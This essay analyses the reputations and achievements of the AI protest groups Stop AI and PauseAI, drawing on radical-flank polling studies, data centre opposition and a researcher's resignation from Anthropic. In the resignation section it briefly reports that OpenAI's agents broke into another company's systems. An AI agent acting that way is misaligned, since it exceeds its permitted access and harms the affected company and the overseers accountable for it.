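The best-known test outside the laboratory concerns Just Stop Oil, whose members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic from 7 to 11 November 2022. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample on 4 November, then question 1,415 of the same people again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth, a long-established charity that relies on petitions, lawsuits and community organising.

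The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase that the researchers equate to 1.75 million people. Average support rose from 4.35 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, a change that chance alone would seldom produce.

Friends of the Earth was slightly more popular after the blockade, but these figures don't show that the blockade was the reason. The United Nations climate summit COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and received heavy coverage. Over the same fortnight, support for climate policies rose by 0.21 points, which Social Change Lab attributes largely to the summit. If so, the summit could easily have raised support for an environmental charity by 0.06 points. Answering the same questions twice may also have made people pay more attention to climate groups. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar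 people who lived through the same fortnight without hearing about the blockade.

They had no such group, but they had a partial substitute, because both times they asked everyone how much they had heard about Just Stop Oil. People whose awareness increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness, on a four-point scale, went with an extra 0.09 points of support (p = 0.007) and 0.14 points of identification (p = 0.004). A summit that raised everyone's support equally could not produce this pattern.

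The summit could explain the result if it affected some people more than others. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the motorway protests and the climate. Social Change Lab argues that if general climate news were responsible, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil should have gone with increased support for climate policies, and it did not. This argument is good but not conclusive, because news about the summit might make people like a familiar charity more without changing their views on policy.

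The awareness figures also have problems. After the blockade, 92% claimed to have heard of Just Stop Oil, but one of the researchers said in a discussion of the results that about 60% also claimed to have heard of an organisation that did not exist. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, apparently the questionnaire, includes a question about "People for Climate Justice", which may be the invented group. Some people probably like to seem well informed and to approve of worthy charities, and anyone more inclined to do so in the second survey would have reported both more awareness of Just Stop Oil and more support for Friends of the Earth. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) made a dataset from the survey public. If it includes the answers about the invented group, someone could check whether growing "awareness" of that group also predicts support for Friends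 of the Earth. If it does, the link between awareness and support has little to do with the blockade.

Even if the link is entirely causal, it explains only about a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 points. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that gives about 0.02 points of extra support. By the same proportion, the blockade would account for a little under one of the 2.6 percentage points. The rest must come from the summit, the repeated questions or chance.

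The questionnaire may also have made the two groups seem more different. Before giving their opinions of either, respondents read descriptions of Just Stop Oil as a group that blocks roads and Friends of the Earth as a charity that uses petitions, and saw photographs of each. Few people encounter the two side by side in daily life. Increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was also unrelated to willingness to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or attend its events.

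Berglund and colleagues wrote in 2026 that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent", and that it was still unclear how Just Stop Oil had affected the wider climate movement.

### Stop AI and PauseAI

None of these studies tested AI groups, so it is unknown whether Stop AI has helped PauseAI, harmed it or made no difference.

Friends of the Earth was more than 50 years old when Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries, and most people in Britain already had some idea of what it did. PauseAI has no such reputation to protect it, so people are more likely to associate it with Stop AI. A reader who has heard of neither group may not notice that "Stop AI" and "PauseAI" are different organisations. Those who look further will find that the groups share origins and a fear of extinction. Some news coverage has also treated them almost as one.

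PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, which helps it contrast with more radical groups. Simpson and colleagues found that tactics matter more than demands, so PauseAI has more to gain from pointing out that it doesn't block doors than from explaining how a pause differs from a permanent ban. PauseAI US's public account of its break with Stop AI is the sort of distancing that worked in Austria.

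Distancing itself from a radical group has a drawback for a moderate group that few people know. If PauseAI states that it has nothing to do with Stop AI, people who had heard of neither learn that the two get confused. Such a statement makes the most sense when a reporter has already brought up Stop AI, and the least sense on a leaflet.

Any contrast between Stop AI and more moderate groups may also be small. Stop AI's members sat in front of a closed office and waited for the police, which is far milder than throwing stones or injuring a guard. A milder radical group should do less to make other groups look moderate, and should also damage them less by association. An ordinary Stop AI blockade therefore probably has a small effect on support for PauseAI, whether positive or negative.

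The experiments on radical flanks provide little evidence about how violence by individuals affects moderate groups, because each experiment attributed the violence to a separate, named organisation. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's own server, so the public could not simply assign him to a rival group and think better of PauseAI by comparison.

Stop AI may be losing support because of PauseAI. In the fracking experiment, Stop Fracking was less popular when readers could compare it with peaceful campaigners who wanted the same thing. Stop AI is not violent, but people who know that PauseAI is already campaigning lawfully for a pause may find it harder to excuse Stop AI for chaining a door.

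PauseAI could itself be the radical flank of more cautious organisations, such as those that only want companies to test their models before release. Its demand is much more radical than theirs, but it marches and lobbies much like any other campaign. If the effect depends on tactics rather than demands, PauseAI makes these organisations look only slightly more reasonable.

### What would show which effect is stronger

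The most informative survey question would be how radical people think PauseAI's tactics are. Researchers could have some people read about a Stop AI blockade and others about a legal Stop AI rally, then describe PauseAI to everyone in the same words. If those who read about the blockade rate PauseAI as less radical than the others do, the effect is contrast; if they rate it as more radical, the effect is association. Researchers could also add a group that reads only about PauseAI, to see whether PauseAI would be better off if Stop AI did not exist.

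The usual design would be more realistic if half the participants waited a week before reading about PauseAI, as someone following the news might. The researchers could also give PauseAI an unrelated name in some versions. If it gets more support under the new name, but only among people who have read about the blockade, the similarity of the names is reducing its support.

Surveying people before and after a real blockade would be harder. Stop AI often announces its protests, so a pollster could question people beforehand, as Social Change Lab did. But if only 5% of Americans heard about the blockade, a survey of 2,000 people would include about 100 of them. The survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.29 standard deviations or more, which is twice the effect Simpson and colleagues found. Detecting the effect they found would take more than 8,000 people. The pollster should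 also ask which group blocked the door, because if a large share answered "PauseAI", that would be direct evidence that people confuse the two groups.

In the meantime, PauseAI could compare its own donations, volunteer sign-ups and replies from politicians' offices in the weeks after Stop AI's blockades with those in other weeks, leaving out any week with big AI news. A rise in all three would suggest that PauseAI benefits from the contrast with Stop AI. If sign-ups rose while politicians stopped replying, the contrast would be helping PauseAI with volunteers, but its association with Stop AI would be hurting it with politicians.

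## How reputation affects what the groups achieve

A good reputation matters to a protest group only if it helps the group get something it wants. Stop AI and PauseAI want at least five things: attention for their warning, recruits and money, allies, changes in how AI companies behave, and new laws or treaties. A tactic that helps with one may hurt another. For example, a blockade that gets a group into the news can also frighten off a donor.

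Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied the last two kinds of outcome. They examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems, and sorted the results into four levels. At the individual level, the people affected get compensation or a reversed decision, as British students did in 2020 after an algorithm lowered their exam grades. At the system level, the owner repairs or withdraws the AI system. At the structural level, laws or policies change, as with the 2025 American law against sexual deepfakes. The lowest level covers symbolic gestures, unresolved disputes and no change.

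Pi and colleagues recorded the target's response at the lowest level, symbolic or absent, in only two of 43 cases. These were Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic and the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Other targets usually at least denied the harm, defended the system or stalled. The researchers say the hunger strike had neither leverage nor a tangible harm that anyone could trace to the company.

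The study's levels measure what the target did, so they leave out any effect a protest has on its own movement. For example, the open letter got the lowest rating, but PauseAI took its name from it. The study also can't show how much reputation matters, because the five influences on the outcome that it lists don't include whether people liked or respected the campaigners. The five are how tangible the harm is, how broad and visible the coalition is, what the target would lose by giving way, whether anyone can enforce a change, and how campaigners frame the problem.

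### Rules of conduct

PauseAI US vets protest signs and keeps the sidewalk clear. In its statement after the threat to OpenAI's staff, reproduced alongside WIRED's report, the group said volunteers must also sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site before a protest, and they forbid exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take as a threat.

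These rules give photographers few striking images and police little reason to arrest anyone. They can't control people who never come to a protest, such as Daniel Moreno-Gama, whose messages on PauseAI's server drew the group into news reports about the attack on Sam Altman's home. The rules also cover threats but not insults, so they did not prevent PauseAI's break with PauseAI US over Holly Elmore's verbal attacks on individuals.

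PauseAI US is a tax-exempt charity, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), so it has a reason to obey the law apart from protecting its reputation. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service ruled that an antiwar group did not qualify for exemption because its main activity was sponsoring protests where it urged people to break local laws. A charity that organised blockades as its main work would therefore risk its tax status.

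Stop AI has had more damage to its reputation to repair. It has parted with both founders, renewed its promise of nonviolence and begun to protest at San Francisco's City Hall. Wynd Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the move to City Hall began before a court ordered her to stay away from OpenAI's headquarters, so the order did not prompt it.

Stop AI has not fully broken with its past. Reichstadter spoke at its press conference in June 2026, and police arrested four members in front of Anthropic's entrance in November. A city supervisor considering a meeting with the group would probably hear about both.

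### What the groups can show for it

Stop AI gets most of its attention when a member breaks the law or risks their health. Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn partly blamed short notice for the poor turnout at her pretrial press conference, but most reporters took an interest only once she was going to jail.

This attention does not seem to have brought in many recruits. About 20 people came to the press conference before the trial, and about 20 came to the one after her sentencing. PauseAI has grown faster, though its best week for sign-ups followed a resignation at Anthropic, not a protest of its own. Reputation may still limit its growth. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes pleasant surprise that PauseAI's strategy, including its nonviolence and its work for a treaty, was more reasonable than expected. If someone interested enough to attend the group's conference had expected worse,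 other sympathetic people may have stayed away.

All the groups are short of money. Longterm Wiki puts PauseAI US's revenue for 2024 at $288,319. PauseAI US raised $100,000 in one appeal, which covered more than a third of its 2025 costs. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post, reported that the international body could fund the British branch only until the end of June 2026 and that the branch had no funding after that. A reader of the post put the branch's minimum costs at £100,000 a year. The branch evidently continued, because Yeni Şafak reported that it led hundreds of people through London later in the year.

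Donors rarely explain why they did not give, so nobody can say how much money these groups have lost because of their reputation. Reputation does worry some people close to them. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* suggested that a funder might make a deal for Elmore to give the name "PauseAI US" to the international organisation. That would be worth paying for only if what one group does under the shared name affects the other.

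PauseAI's best documented success with allies came in August 2025, when TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, released by PauseAI UK, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment on safety testing. The group's respectability plausibly helped, because politicians take a bigger risk by signing a letter from people on trial for a blockade. The modest request probably helped too, since asking a company to keep a promise is much easier to support than a global pause.

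Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, Public Citizen, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race among its partners for a protest on 20 October 2026, but not PauseAI or Stop AI. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted Congress to regulate AI as well as a freeze on its rapid development. The organisers may have thought PauseAI and Stop AI too controversial, but PauseAI keeps its distance from general anti-AI campaigns and may not have wanted to join. Being linked to Stop AI evidently didn't rule a group out, since the partners include its loose affiliate Evitable.

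There is little evidence about how the groups have affected company conduct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not respond to Reichstadter during his 30-day fast. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" with OpenAI's chief scientist and other senior figures. According to the Greek news site Insider (2026), the signatories said that industry and governments might need the option of buying time to deal with AI's risks, but that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco that month with a very similar message. The similarity could be a sign of influence, but the executives' companies were competing with each other, which gave them their own reasons to worry about a race.

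PauseAI US argues that it can do good without winning a treaty. It expects most of its effect to come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. This is plausible but very hard to check, because almost any safety law would look like a success for PauseAI US, including one that would have passed anyway. In the experiments on radical flanks, radical demands did little to help moderates, which is also discouraging for a group with mild tactics.

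Local law has not been an easier route so far. In September 2026 Stop the AI Race ended its march at City Hall and, according to Africanews, asked the mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. It is unclear whether they replied. San Francisco can refuse permission for a building, but it has no obvious power over which models a company trains.

### The case against caution

The targets of an orderly protest can ignore it. David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, told Stop AI's supporters before Kaufmyn's trial that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", and urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately. Someone who agrees with him might find it absurd for protesters to ask a company's security guards where to stand.

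Some lawful marchers also doubt how much protest can achieve. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher at the July march, said that demonstrations alone may not be enough but could prompt people to contact their representatives, Hindustan Times reported. On 14 November, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI to ask for a treaty between the United States and China. According to the Greek news site Zougla (2026), a Berkeley student there told reporters that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but she thought that enough people whispering together would eventually make a lot of noise.

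Less orderly movements have sometimes won. In the late 1990s, European opponents of genetically modified crops tore up test fields and staged theatrical protests, and the European Union stopped approving new modified crops for several years. But the protesters also had allies in several governments, and shoppers could refuse to buy the food. AI protesters have few such allies, and people would have to give up a useful product to join a boycott.

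The record of Stop AI and PauseAI doesn't favour disruption either. Stop AI has blocked doors since 2024 and remains tiny, while PauseAI has grown, raised money and found politicians willing to sign a letter. The comparison isn't a fair test, because Kirchner's disappearance would have damaged Stop AI whatever its tactics, and PauseAI had a wealthy funder. But it does suggest that the attention a blockade brings is hard to turn into growth, money or political support.

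### Neighbours of data centres

Residents who oppose data centres have had far more effect on what companies build. The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. It searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for projects that have met opposition. Of the figures below, the 2025 total appeared in Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*, the next in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and the last in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

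| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

"Blocked or delayed" covers very different results. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counts a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if the timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked.

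Even a blocked project may move to another site. If a developer withdraws a plan and proposes a similar one nearby, Data Center Watch counts the old plan as blocked and the new one as a separate project. One developer, Tract, withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later. The withdrawn project made up more than three-quarters of the blocked investment in the report. Data Center Watch also warns against crediting opposition alone for stalled projects, since projects stall for lack of electricity, infrastructure or customers too.

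Estimates of cancelled data center investment differ widely. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites Heatmap Pro's finding that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of projects that year after sustained local opposition, half of it between July and September. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the investment halted in those three months at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost, so any total is rough. Still, Heatmap's data suggest that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, and no group protesting against AGI has come close to that record.

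Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data centre business of the property firm JLL, told Fortune (2026) that opposition to the centres was "becoming a huge problem". He had counted seven or eight recent deals in which opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up signs.

Residents might succeed because of who they are. Someone who complains about noise and electricity bills has an obvious stake and doesn't have to persuade anyone that the world might end. Politicians in both parties can take their side. Data Center Watch found that 55% of the elected officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans. (This is probably the source of the claim that Republicans head 55% of the opposition, which wrongly suggests that the figure covers all opponents.) President Trump's claim that only China was happy about the opposition has not obviously made the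 residents look like extremists.

But residents also have power that AI protesters lack. Data centres need permits from local officials who depend on residents' votes, whereas companies don't need a town's permission to train a larger model. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had backed an Amazon data centre. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar and got the town to remove data centres from its zoning rules, which Pi and colleagues count as a system-level success within a year.

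A defeat in Texas shows how much a local government's legal authority matters. Hill County was among the earliest Texas counties to halt new data centres in rural areas, in its case for a year. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported that the county withdrew the ban after a developer sued. The county's legal authority was in doubt, even though the residents were still neighbours with the same complaints.

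Turnout also matters more locally, because 200 people can decide a small-town election but protesters outside OpenAI can't vote out its chief executive. Local groups also far outnumber AI protest groups. The number of local groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 a few months later, according to Fortune (2026), and opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on one weekend in July.

Timing also helps, because residents can act before construction starts. Some towns now act even earlier. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centre development for six months although it had received no proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The same briefing found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections, so officials may be responding to a weaker electoral threat than they think.

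Legal power therefore probably explains more of the difference than neighbours' good reputation does, though a good reputation makes that power easier to use. Researchers could test this by comparing towns where residents object equally strongly but only some councils have the authority to refuse.

These victories also advance PauseAI's goals less than the dollar figures suggest. Tom's Hardware reported that the largest data centre companies still expected to spend $745 billion in 2026. Companies can often build elsewhere, though statewide restrictions, such as those New York and Texas introduced in 2026, are harder to avoid.

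### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Protesters had been making the same accusation outside the companies' offices for more than two years. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* put the views at more than 115 million, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), later put them at 169 million. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for many views, but no AI protest has come close to either figure.

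People inside Anthropic answered Coxon at once, whereas Reichstadter had received no reply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), said Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. paddo quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

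An insider can provide evidence that a protester can't. Coxon could say what his colleagues feared in private, while Reichstadter could only quote what they had said in public. Coxon also gave up Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, which made it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still held shares in OpenAI. However, he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals.

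But being an insider can't be the whole explanation. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* described Coxon's departure as the latest in a string of safety resignations. By paddo's count, his resignation got 28 times as many views as the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, a more senior insider who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. Coxon had better timing, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July and industry leaders had just signed a statement about slowing down. Hubinger's public agreement must also have helped, because it made one man's opinion look like a common view at the company.

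Coxon's resignation greatly helped the groups attract attention and recruits. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped, and the organisers of the October walkout put Hubinger's estimate of the risk, above 10%, on their website. The resignation did not immediately produce a big crowd. The San Francisco march nine days later was far smaller than July's, though it was on a working Thursday and the July march was on a Saturday.

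It also did not stop Anthropic. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed, then presented a plan to keep building. Even a critic with an excellent reputation and an enormous audience may be unable to make a company act.

Employees have more power when many of them act together, but their influence also depends on whether the company is free to do what they ask. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and several resigned. Within months, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Hundreds of Google and Amazon workers later protested without success against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Pi and colleagues point out that the Nimbus contract prevents the companies from withdrawing their services.

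This gives protesters a reason to care what AI researchers think of them, perhaps more than what the general public thinks. At the September march, they called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits. Researchers who are already worried about AI are more likely to listen to protesters who share that worry than to those who call them murderers.

### Credit for decisions

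It is unclear whether any AI company or legislator has publicly credited Stop AI or PauseAI with a decision. Max Blair, an organiser of the September march, told Torrez that politicians and the heads of AI companies were making "some pushes" towards reining in the technology, but that a groundswell of public support was still needed. He did not claim that protesters had caused those pushes.

Public statements crediting the groups would be weak evidence of their influence anyway. A company that gives in to protesters has a reason to deny it, since admitting it could encourage more protests, and a legislator may thank campaigners for a bill that was already written. Stronger evidence would come from private records, such as a draft that changed after a meeting with PauseAI or an internal message about how to respond to a blockade.

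PauseAI could learn something about the value of its reputation by asking the British parliamentarians who signed its letter whether they had checked how the group behaves. If most had, the group's rules probably helped win their signatures, but if most had read only the letter, its modest request is a better explanation.
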